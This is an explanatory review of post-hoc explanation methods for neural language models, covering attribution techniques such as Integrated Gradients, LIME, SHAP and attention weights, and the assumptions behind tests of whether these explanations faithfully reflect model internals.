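# Post-hoc explanations of neural language models and whether they reflect model internals

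## What post-hoc explanations are and what it means for one to be faithful

A neural language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text using millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, tuned by training on large amounts of writing. Because nobody chose the weights by hand, we can't read off from them why the model labelled a review as negative or ranked one job applicant above another. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output, produced by a separate step after training, for a model that was not built to provide one. It can be a heat map, which colours the input words by their share in the output, or a sentence in ordinary English. Researchers have argued for a decade about whether such accounts describe what the model actually computed.

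The alternative to post-hoc explanation is an inherently interpretable model, which is built or trained so that a stated kind of explanation is part of its computation. The usual example is a small decision tree, where each node is a rule and the path through the rules is the explanation. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, list these advantages of post-hoc methods: they work on existing models, they don't affect the model's performance, and a court or company can apply them after something has gone wrong. Some researchers would prefer that people build interpretable models from the start, but Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that a model's inherent interpretability is only a claim until someone has checked it.

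### From words to probabilities

Take a short film review: "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting." A model that has to judge its sentiment first cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up each token in a large table and replaces it with a vector, a list of numbers called an embedding. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, these vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector at each position, as *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) sets out:

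$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + m_i^{l}$$

Here $h_i^{l}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $l$. The term $a_i^{l}$ carries information from other positions through a mechanism called attention, and $m_i^{l}$ is the output of a small network that works on position $i$ alone. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by one more matrix to get a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts these scores into probabilities for the next token (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024). A review classifier does the same with a few labels instead of the vocabulary. Below, $f(x)$ is the probability or raw score that the model gives to one chosen label, such as "negative", on input $x$.

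Anyone who has the model file can print every weight and every hidden state, but the numbers do not come in units that mean anything to a person. A single neuron (one entry in a layer's list of numbers) often responds to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network represents more features in a layer than the layer has neurons, so features have to share neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that the hypothesis remains unproven for large language models, and that a neuron can respond to unrelated things even when there are enough neurons for every feature.

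AI systems have recently made some progress in reading weights directly. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) cites results in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra named the game that a small network had been trained on, and repaired a failing control network by editing 3.5% of its weights. In the paper's own experiment, Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, received the complete weights of small image networks as plain text, with no means of running them. Claude recovered real structure, but apparently by recognising familiar architectures and datasets. The experiment gave no evidence that it could trace an arbitrary network, and these networks are tiny compared with a language model.

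### Ways of producing an explanation

The most direct approach is to delete a word and see what happens. Leave-one-out gives token $i$ the score

$$f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i}),$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the review without that token. For the nine words of the example this takes nine extra runs of the model. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, used a version that measures the relative change in the model's loss on the correct label, and found that many words had negative scores. In the review "an intermittently pleasing but mostly routine effort", which is negative, the word "pleasing" scored −0.72: the network did much better without it. One limitation is plain from the formula. If a review contains both "hate" and "awful", deleting either one may change very little, and both come out looking unimportant.

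Gradient-based attribution replaces the deletion with a tiny nudge. The gradient is the rate at which $f$ changes as the numbers in a token's embedding $e_i$ change, and software can compute it for all tokens in one backward pass through the network. Multiplying it by the embedding gives gradient times input:

$$e_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial e_i}$$

*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes this product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. It therefore takes little compute to approximate the effect of deleting a word this way, but the approximation is good only where $f$ is close to linear between the word's embedding and zero.

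Post-hoc explanations are often unfaithful. The example review comes from *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2015), which draws heat maps from the size of the gradient alone. One of the models tested, a simple recurrent network (an older design that reads word by word), correctly classified the review as very negative, but its heat map highlighted "the plot is interesting" and not "I hate the movie". When the researchers entered only the clause "though the plot is interesting", the network classified it as positive with high confidence. The negative classification must therefore have come from the words that the heat map left blank.

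Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show the same failure in a function small enough to check by hand. Let $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$. This rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and is flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit, although moving it from 0 to 2 produced the entire output. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along the straight line from a neutral baseline $x'$ to the actual input:

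$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the small example the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the score is $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$, as it should be. This is an instance of a general identity called completeness:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x')$$

For text, $x_i$ is a single coordinate of a word's embedding, and the word's score is the sum of its coordinates' scores. The baseline can be a vector of zeros. In practice, approximating the integral takes 20 to 300 gradient calls. Completeness guarantees that the scores add up to the right total, but not that the total is divided correctly among the words.

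LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, needs no access to the inside of the model. It makes many copies of the review with random words missing, runs the model on each copy $z$, and fits a simple linear formula $g$ to the results. The formula's input, $z'$, is a list of ones and zeros that records which words are present. The fit minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2,$$

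where the weight $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for copies that are closer to the original. A cap on the number of words in $g$ keeps the explanation short, and the coefficients of $g$ serve as the attribution scores. Ribeiro and colleagues are frank about the catch: if the model is strongly non-linear even in the neighbourhood of the input, there may be no faithful linear formula to find.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrowed from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its players. Their method, SHAP, treats the words as players. With $N$ for the set of all $n$ words and $v(S)$ for the model's expected output when only the words in the set $S$ are known, word $i$ gets

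$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

A word's SHAP score is the average difference the word makes to the model's output over every order in which the words could be added. Nine words have 512 subsets, which is manageable. A page of text has far too many, so Lundberg and Lee estimate the scores from a sample of subsets with a weighted regression, much as LIME does. They also prove that these are the only additive scores with three desirable properties, one of which is that the scores sum to the model's output.

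The proof takes $v$ as given, but defining $v$ requires deciding what it means for a word to be unknown. One can replace the word with words drawn at random from other texts, or only with words that fit the rest of the sentence. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that the two choices agree only when the input features are independent of each other, and the words of a sentence hardly ever are. Methods can also disagree on a function that is fully understood. Sundararajan and colleagues consider $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$ because it is the smaller number all along the path, while the Shapley value gives each input half the credit. They call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". Sarpong and Commey write more generally that "there is no assumption-free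 feature-attribution method."

Attention weights seem to avoid these choices, since the model has already computed them. At each position $i$ a transformer compares a query vector $q_i$ with a key vector $k_j$ for every position $j$ it can look at, and turns the results into weights that sum to one:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right),$$

where $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors. The weights set how much each position contributes to a weighted average that the model passes on to its next step. To get an explanation, one simply colours the words by their weights. Madsen and colleagues class attention as intrinsic for this reason, although reading the weights as a record of which words mattered is still an interpretation that someone adds afterwards. A transformer also computes a separate set of weights in each of several "heads" in every layer,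 so the person drawing the heat map has to pick one set or average them.

Free-text explanations use sentences instead of scores. For the example, a model might write, "The reviewer hates the film, and an interesting plot does not make up for that." Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes systems that predict first from systems that explain first. A system that predicts first draws an answer $\hat{y}$ from $p(\hat{y} \mid x)$ and then an explanation $z$ from $p(z \mid x, \hat{y})$. A system that explains first draws $z$ from $p(z \mid x)$ and then $\hat{y}$ from $p(\hat{y} \mid x, z)$, so the explanation can affect the answer. When the answer comes first, nothing in the procedure makes the explanation reflect the computation that produced the answer. If the explanation comes from a separate component trained on human explanations,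 that component will tend to write what a person would have said.

### Faithful and plausible

That last case shows why researchers distinguish faithfulness from plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents the process by which the model reached its output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a human reader. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) illustrates the difference with two extremes. A printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful, but no audience would find it plausible. If readers were instead asked which words settled the matter for them, and their answers were presented as the explanation of the model, they would find it entirely convincing even though it had nothing to do with the model.

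An explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg invented a system that shows this. It draws a heat map over the input text, highlighting random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. On the film review, a correct verdict might come with "movie" and "plot" highlighted, and an incorrect one with only the full stop. Users soon trust the sensible-looking maps and doubt the others, and their decisions improve. The maps help users judge whether the model is right, but because the highlighted tokens are chosen at random, they show nothing about how it reached its answer. This case is extreme, but any correlation between how good the explanations look and how often the model is right will help users to some degree, so better decisions are not evidence that the explanations are faithful.

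The invented system would be good enough for some purposes. A person playing a trivia game with an AI assistant needs only a cue that tracks correctness to decide when to accept its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg give a contrasting case, in which a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

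Developers need faithful explanations to detect when a model relies on a shortcut. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. LIME showed that it relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are words from the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. An explanation that highlighted religious vocabulary would have been more plausible, but it would have hidden the shortcut. An auditor checking a credit model for discrimination also needs faithful explanations, but the company may prefer the shortcut to stay hidden. Lyu and colleagues cite experiments in which unfaithful explanations concealed a model's reliance on race or gender.

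It is hard to check whether an explanation is faithful because there is no direct way to compare it with the model's true process. That process exists only as an enormous list of multiplications and additions, and there is no agreed way to convert the list into shares for nine words. Such a conversion would itself be the explanation, which would make LIME unnecessary. Asking people to judge doesn't help either, because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation would not need one. A strange result is also hard to interpret. If a heat map of the film review puts most of its colour on "the", the model may really depend on "the", or the method may have gone wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that no experimental test they could think of distinguished a misbehaving model from a misbehaving attribution method, or either of these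 from side effects of altering the input.

Every test of faithfulness therefore uses a substitute for the model's true process. Some researchers delete the words an explanation highlights and check how the output changes. Others compare the explanations of two models that give the same answers, or plant a clue in the training data so that they know in advance what a good explanation should find. Each substitute is informative only if some assumption about models holds. Jacovi and Goldberg trace the tests they reviewed to three such assumptions.

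## Three assumptions behind the tests of faithfulness

Each of the three assumptions links a model's reasoning, which nobody can observe directly, to something observable. Jacovi and Goldberg call them the model assumption, the prediction assumption and the linearity assumption. In 2020 they identified these assumptions in other researchers' tests and wrote them down as the field's working definitions of faithfulness. They did not claim that the assumptions were true. They left debate over their merits to later work, and said in a footnote that they did not necessarily endorse the linearity assumption. All three are false as general statements, but some of the tests remain useful because a test may need only half of the assumption behind it.

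### Same predictions, same reasoning

The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg draw two corollaries from it. The first is that an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same decisions. The second is that an explanation is unfaithful if it leads to different decisions than the model it explains.

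The corollary about differing decisions assumes only that the same reasoning produces the same predictions, which is hard to dispute for a deterministic program. If the explanation is itself a small model, such as a decision tree, and it classifies a review as positive when the original model classifies it as negative, the two can't have used the same reasoning. Researchers therefore measure fidelity, the share of inputs on which the explanation reproduces the model's decision. If a computer can't run the explanation, they can show it to a person along with the input and ask what the model will decide. Lyu and colleagues point out that an explanation can make this prediction easy by giving away the answer. In the extreme case, it consists only of the predicted label and explains nothing. So although low fidelity is evidence against an explanation, a high score shows only that the outputs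 agree.

The corollary about two models depends on the other half of the assumption, that the same predictions imply the same reasoning. This is false even for ordinary programs, such as the two sorting programs that Lyu and colleagues use as an example. One inserts each number into its place in a growing list, and the other splits the list in half, sorts the halves and merges them. Both return the same result for every input, but a correct account of one would be wrong for the other. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) constructs two small artificial networks for which this is also true. One has units that feed back into each other, and the other is a chain in which signals travel only forwards. Their output probabilities at the moment they respond are identical for every input, so experiments that only set the input and read the output at that moment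 cannot tell them apart, however many are run, but recording a single interior unit can.

Training also produces such differences without anyone designing them. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) studies networks that learn to add numbers on a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2. Some treat each number as an angle and add the angles. Others treat the numbers as points on a circle and work from the midpoint between them. Which method a network tends to learn depends on details such as its width. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds that both kinds carry out the same, more abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. Whether two networks use the same reasoning process therefore depends on the level of description, which the model assumption doesn't specify.

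In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) took BERT, a language model from 2018, and further trained 100 copies of it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. But their accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2% on pairs with the subject and object swapped, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the copies that generalised relatively well used syntax, while the others treated a sentence roughly as an unordered bag of words.

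This result is strictly consistent with the model assumption, because the copies disagree on the swapped sentences. But it shows a risk in how people use the assumption, because nobody can compare two language models on every possible text. A researcher with only the standard test would have judged these hundred models nearly equivalent.

He and colleagues looked inside ten copies of Pythia-160m, a small language model, whose training differed only in the random seed. Each test sentence mentioned two people, such as Mary and John, and broke off as John was handing something over. The model had to supply the other name, and all ten copies were 91 to 99% accurate. To find the attention heads that carried the answer, the researchers ran the model on a second sentence with a different correct name and copied the outputs of selected heads from that run into the first. If the model then preferred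 the second sentence's answer, those heads carried it. In two copies, a single head was enough on more than 90% of the sentence pairs. Four copies needed two heads, three needed three, and the smallest sufficient set found in the last copy had five. Any explanation that names the heads therefore has to differ from copy to copy, although one can argue that three heads do the same job as one, only spread out.

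Two models can compute the same function $f$ with different internals, so a method that gives them different explanations may be right. This matters for the dispute over attention weights, in which researchers used such pairs of models as evidence. Leave-one-out and Shapley values have the opposite problem. Their formulas depend only on $f$, so they always pass a test that requires the same explanation for both models, however much the internals differ.

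### Similar inputs, similar reasoning

The prediction assumption is that, on similar inputs, a single model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. It follows that a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. To test a method, a researcher changes the input slightly, confirms that the output has stayed the same, and checks whether the explanation has changed. One pair of inputs that violates the assumption's corollary is enough to disprove faithfulness, but proving it would require checking an enormous number of pairs.

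*Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (Sinha, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduces ExplainFooler, a program that automatically searches for pairs of similar texts that get the same label but different heat maps. It ranks the words of a text by leave-one-out, then replaces them with near-synonyms, starting with the most important. It discards versions that change the predicted label or stray too far from the original meaning, and keeps the remaining version whose heat map differs most from the original. In one example, "a sometimes tedious film" becomes "a sometimes exasperating film" and finally "a occasionally exasperating flick". The model labels every version negative, but the heat maps look less and less alike.

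The researchers compared heat maps by rank correlation, which is 1 when two maps rank the words in the same order and near 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation fell by over 20% on average when fewer than 10% of the words were changed. For DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, with Integrated Gradients on film reviews, it was 0.65 with fewer than 10% of the words changed and 0.31 with 40 to 50% changed. Some of this drop comes from searching for the worst case, since choosing randomly among the permitted versions gave 0.80 and 0.47. LIME did about as badly as Integrated Gradients, and Sinha and colleagues concluded that both are fragile. *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (2022) explicitly treats such fragility as a failure of faithfulness.

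Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) reply in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* that the model's reasoning may have changed, in which case a faithful heat map should change too. An unchanged label is weak evidence of unchanged reasoning, because even a model that picked between two labels at random would repeat its answer half the time.

To show that this can happen, they needed a model whose reasons they could see without using an attribution method. They trained a two-stage model in which an extractor picks 20% of the words in a film review and a classifier sees only those words. They then searched for synonym replacements that kept the label but changed the selection. With 10% of the words replaced, 31.8% of the reviews had a version whose selected words shared none with the original selection, even when synonyms were counted as the same word. With 20% replaced, the figure was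 50.5%. These results show that a model can keep its answer while using different evidence, but not that the models in the ExplainFooler study did so, because those models had no such extractor.

The ExplainFooler data are mixed on whether the model or the explanation is to blame when heat maps change. In the "tedious film" chain, the label stayed the same, but the model's confidence dropped from 0.98 to 0.57. For RoBERTa, a more robust relative of BERT, the heat maps also changed, but average confidence remained at 0.98 after four replacements. To help tell which was to blame, Sinha and colleagues included a BERT hardened by training on synonym attacks. With Integrated Gradients on film reviews, its heat maps changed even more than DistilBERT's. Ju and colleagues recommend using hardened models and leaving out low-confidence predictions as a remedy. However, hardening trains a model to keep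 its label, which it can do even if the way it reaches that label changes.

It is also hard to say when two texts are similar. One can change every pixel of a photograph imperceptibly, but a word is either replaced or not, and the model may represent two synonyms very differently. For these reasons, Lyu and colleagues advise against using robustness to measure faithfulness, although they think stable explanations are easier for people to use.

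Newer work tests the assumption by examining circuits inside the model. A circuit is a small set of a network's components and connections that reproduces the network's behaviour on a task when the researcher disables the rest. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, found separate circuits for variants of the same task, such as active and passive wordings, and tried each circuit on the other variant. Of 136 pairs across three models, only 43 worked in both directions, while 86 worked in one direction and 7 in neither. Working in one direction could mean that one mechanism contains the other. One task was to recall which object is in which box. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object in the list recovered 93% of the model's performance on those questions, but 27% on questions about the eighth.

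Circuits can also have different connections but perform the same computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five models for one copying task, using common tokens for some and rare tokens for others. The connections differed, but the circuits largely worked on each other's inputs, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of their performance. Different connections therefore don't by themselves show different reasoning. A stricter test is whether each circuit can do the other's work, and most of the pairs in Rai and colleagues still failed it in at least one direction. Whether a model reasons similarly about similar inputs depends on the task and on what changes between the inputs. Researchers have to look inside the model to find out, which the robustness test was supposed to make unnecessary.

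### Independent contributions

The linearity assumption holds that some parts of the input matter more to the model's reasoning than others, and that the contributions of different parts are independent of each other. Jacovi and Goldberg draw the cautious corollary that heat maps can be faithful under certain circumstances. Under this assumption, researchers can test a heat map's ranking of words by deleting the highest-ranked words, which should change the output, or the lowest-ranked words, which should leave it the same.

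A very small classifier is enough to show what goes wrong. It outputs 1 if a review contains "superb" or "moving", and 0 otherwise. Let $a$ and $b$ be 1 when "superb" and "moving" are present. Then

$$f(a,b) = \max(a,b) = a + b - ab.$$

If the contributions were independent, there would be no $ab$ term. Either word alone raises the output from 0 to 1, so the two together would raise it to 2.

Now take a review that contains both words. Leave-one-out gives "superb" the score $f(1,1) - f(0,1) = 1 - 1 = 0$, and "moving" gets 0 in the same way. For the Shapley value there are two orders in which to add the words. "Superb" contributes 1 if it comes first and 0 if "moving" is already there:

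$$\phi_{\text{superb}} = \tfrac12\bigl[f(1,0)-f(0,0)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[f(1,1)-f(0,1)\bigr] = \tfrac12 .$$

"Moving" also gets one half. Finally, one can keep a single word and delete everything else. The output remains 1, so either word suffices.

All three results are correct, but they are answers to different questions. The zeros tell us whether the output would change if this one word disappeared, and it wouldn't. The halves tell us how to divide the output of 1 fairly between the words, on one definition of fairness. The last result tells us whether the word is enough by itself. None of the three results alone reveals that the rule is an "or". The Shapley scores are the same for a classifier that requires both words:

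| Review containing both words | Rule: "superb" or "moving" | Rule: "superb" and "moving" |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out scores | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Shapley values | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Output with one word alone | 1 | 0 |

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a two-input network to show that gradients also assign zero importance to both inputs once the output has levelled off.

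The example also shows why tests of a heat map can contradict each other. If the heat map highlights only "superb", it fails a test of whether the prediction depends on the highlighted words, because deleting "superb" doesn't change the output. It passes a test of whether the highlighted words suffice, because keeping only "superb" also leaves the output unchanged. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that readers can't tell from a highlight alone whether it means that the prediction depends on the word or that the word suffices for the prediction. They compare eight published measures and prove, for three of them, that any two can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

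Real language models contain many such interactions. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) masked random parts of an input, recorded the model's output each time, and fitted formulas to predict the outputs for new masks. Formulas that included combinations of words or sentences were about 15 to 25% more accurate than purely additive ones, on average over four datasets, which included film reviews and question answering with 8-billion-parameter Llama models. More data did not close the gap, because the additive formulas stopped improving. On the film reviews, a formula needed only about 200 terms to do well, so the interactions are few enough to list, but a heat map with one score per word cannot show them.

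### Human annotations as the correct answer

In an older method, researchers ask people which words matter and score an explanation by how well it agrees with their answers. For example, SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, has sentiment labels for individual words, so researchers can check whether a heat map marks the positive words as positive. Researchers who use this method assume that the model reasons as people do.

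Ju and colleagues tested that assumption on RACE, a set of reading-comprehension problems from exams, each with a passage, a question and several possible answers. They trained a BERT model on complete problems, and it reached 65.7% accuracy. Then they replaced every question with an empty string. The model gave the same answer as before on 64.0% of the problems, including 68.4% of those it had originally answered correctly. In most of these cases its confidence fell by less than 0.1. A person would need the question and would highlight it if asked what mattered, but a faithful heat map may give it little weight for many of these predictions.

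The experiment shows that the question wasn't necessary in those cases, which is enough to make human highlights unsafe to treat as the correct answers. It doesn't show that the model ignored the question in all of them. Blanking the question is leave-one-out applied to a whole sentence, and the "superb" and "moving" example shows that deleting something the model uses can leave the output unchanged. Ju and colleagues allow that agreement with people has some value as evidence. If a method developed without human annotations still matches them, the match presumably came from the model. Disagreement isn't evidence against the method, because the model may use the input in ways people wouldn't expect.

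In their guidelines, Jacovi and Goldberg rule out this habit and any reliance on human judgement, user performance or unchecked claims of inherent interpretability. They also ask researchers to state whether they are evaluating faithfulness or plausibility, and to avoid using human-provided correct labels, since a method has to explain the model's mistakes as well as its successes.

### Counterexamples and degrees of faithfulness

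If explanations must be perfectly faithful, researchers will always be able to find counterexamples. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information, which means it must differ from that reasoning on some inputs. In the table above, for example, an "or" and an "and" have the same pair of Shapley values. Jacovi and Goldberg expected researchers to keep disproving one method after another this way, and considered it unproductive. Their argument implies that errors exist, but doesn't establish how common or serious they are.

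They wanted researchers to measure that instead, and to say when a method is faithful enough to be useful. A method might be faithful enough for classifying sentiment in film reviews but not for question answering, or for one model but not another. It might also be reliable in one region of the input space, such as a group of similar texts or even a single text. They left the formal definition as a challenge to the field.

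Later researchers have proposed several graded measures. The accuracy score in Butler and colleagues is one, since it applies to a single input and its masked variants. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) criticizes the earlier framework for leaving the operational details open, and proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. The observer predicts the model's answer to a slightly altered question, with and without seeing the explanation, and the score is how much the explanation improves accuracy. Researchers can compute this score for any model and task. But both measures depend on outputs alone, so they can't distinguish two models that reach the same outputs by different steps.

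A procedure by He and colleagues tests claims about a network's internals and limits the chance of asserting a false one to a level chosen in advance. A typical claim is that at most three attention heads carry the answer on more than 90% of prompts, for one named model and one task. They certified 220 of 223 such claims in models of up to 7.6 billion parameters. The usual practice of estimating from 100 prompts did much worse in their tests on smaller models. When a claim was false by half a percentage point, this method still accepted it 38% of the time.

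These scores have no common scale, and none has a threshold for "faithful enough". Lyu and colleagues recommend using more than one kind of test and stating the assumptions of each. Sun still describes validation as an open problem, with verdicts that vary by task and model. Shanklin and colleagues think a single scale is the wrong goal, because people must decide what an explanation claims before grading it, and that depends on how the explanation will be used. Their example is the notice that US lenders must send rejected applicants, stating the principal reasons for the decision. One purpose of the notice is to discourage discrimination, which requires listing the factors the decision actually rested on. Another is to show applicants where they fell short, so they can improve or correct an error. The researchers examined a procedure proposed at Wells Fargo for selecting the reasons, and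 found that these legal purposes justified some of its choices but did not settle others.

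## Attention weights as explanations

For years researchers coloured the words of a text by their attention weights and read the result as an explanation. In 2019 several groups tested whether this was justified, mostly on text classifiers with a single attention layer near the end of the network. These classifiers were much simpler than today's language models.

### One weight per word

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, describe the typical design. A BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text once from left to right and once from right to left, produces a hidden state $h_i$ for each word. Because of the two readings, $h_i$ also carries information about the words on either side. The attention layer gives every hidden state a raw score $u_i$ and turns the scores into weights:

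$$u_i = w^\top \tanh(W h_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp u_i}{\sum_k \exp u_k}$$

The model learns $w$ and $W$ in training. A final layer with parameters $\theta$ then receives the weighted average of the hidden states and outputs a probability:

$$\hat y = \sigma(z), \qquad z = \theta \cdot \sum_i \alpha_i h_i$$

Here $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

The attention weight $\alpha_i$ applies to the hidden state $h_i$, but the heat map shows it on word $i$. The weights look like an explanation of the model's output because there is exactly one per word. The final layer also receives the text only through the weighted average of the hidden states, so a word with a weight near zero seems to have played no part. In machine translation, where researchers first inspected attention, the weights often matched words with their translations. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky wrote in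 2016 that "attention provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models".

### Agreement with other methods

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that attention weights that faithfully explain a prediction should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and that changing the weights should change the prediction. They trained BiLSTM classifiers on film reviews, tweets about drug side effects, newsgroup posts, news articles and hospital discharge summaries. They also trained models to answer questions and to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

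For each text, they ranked the words by attention, by gradient (in effect, the absolute value of gradient times input) and by leave-one-out. They compared the rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On the film-review sentences of SST, $\tau$ between attention and gradients averaged about 0.4. Ignoring ties, the two rankings put about 70% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance. The average $\tau$ between attention and leave-one-out was about 0.34. On newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, $\tau$ between attention and gradients averaged only about 0.1.

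Jain and Wallace then replaced the BiLSTM with a simple encoder that processes each word separately, without its neighbours, before the attention layer averages the results. On SST, $\tau$ between attention and gradients rose to 0.69. Some algebra shows why. They computed gradients with the attention weights held fixed, so the effect of a small change in the embedding $e_t$ of word $t$ is

$$\text{simple encoder: } \frac{\partial z}{\partial e_t} = \alpha_t\,\frac{\partial (\theta\cdot h_t)}{\partial e_t}, \qquad \text{BiLSTM: } \frac{\partial z}{\partial e_t} = \sum_i \alpha_i\,\frac{\partial (\theta\cdot h_i)}{\partial e_t}.$$

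With the simple encoder, a word's attention weight scales its entire effect on the output. In a BiLSTM, a word influences the representation at every position, so it can strongly affect the output even if its own weight is close to zero.

Jain and Wallace pointed out that gradients and leave-one-out mostly agreed with each other better than either did with attention, by more than 0.2 on average, though they did not treat either measure as the correct answer. They conceded that the many irrelevant words in a text add noise to $\tau$, but this noise should also have lowered the correlations between gradients and leave-one-out. Even their main critics found this part of the work convincing.

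Later research cast doubt on agreement between methods as a criterion. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the dispute, describes a comparison of attention with LIME, Integrated Gradients and three other methods. All of them agreed only slightly with one another, and the researchers who made the comparison advised against using consistency between methods as a test. A low correlation therefore doesn't show that attention is the method at fault. The algebra is a better reason to distrust attention, because it applies whichever measure is used.

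### Different weights, same prediction

In their other experiments, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights but kept the hidden states and the final layer fixed. One film review concluded "what a waste of time". The model gave it a 0.01 probability of being positive, and the attention heat map highlighted "waste". When they randomly shuffled the weights among the words 100 times, the median change in the output was 0.006.

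Jain and Wallace also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01. For this review, the search found weights that were mostly on "was", and the output was still 0.01. They argued that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the prediction, so highlighting either one is misleading. They measured the difference between two sets of weights with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 for identical weights to a maximum of about 0.69 for weights on entirely different words. For many texts, the search found weights whose divergence from the originals was close to the maximum.

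Such alternatives are easy to find because the score inside $\sigma$ is itself a weighted average:

$$z = \sum_i \alpha_i s_i, \qquad s_i = \theta \cdot h_i$$

Suppose the BiLSTM has spread the effect of "waste" over the sentence, so that $s_i = -4$ at a dozen positions. Whether all the weight is on one of them or spread equally over the twelve, $z = -4$ and the probability is about 0.02. Shuffling the weights does little for the same reason if most hidden states are alike, and Bastings and Filippova cite work that found them to be very similar in such networks. The discharge summaries of diabetic patients were an exception. A few words in them nearly determine the prediction, and moving the weights away from those words changed the output a lot.

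Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that attention weights can't be swapped out independently, because the attention layer is trained with the rest of the network to produce them. Jain and Wallace had substituted weights that no trained attention layer had produced, searching separately for each text. An average review in the IMDb dataset has 179 words, so the search could adjust 179 weights while holding only one number, the model's output, steady. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation", so finding a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

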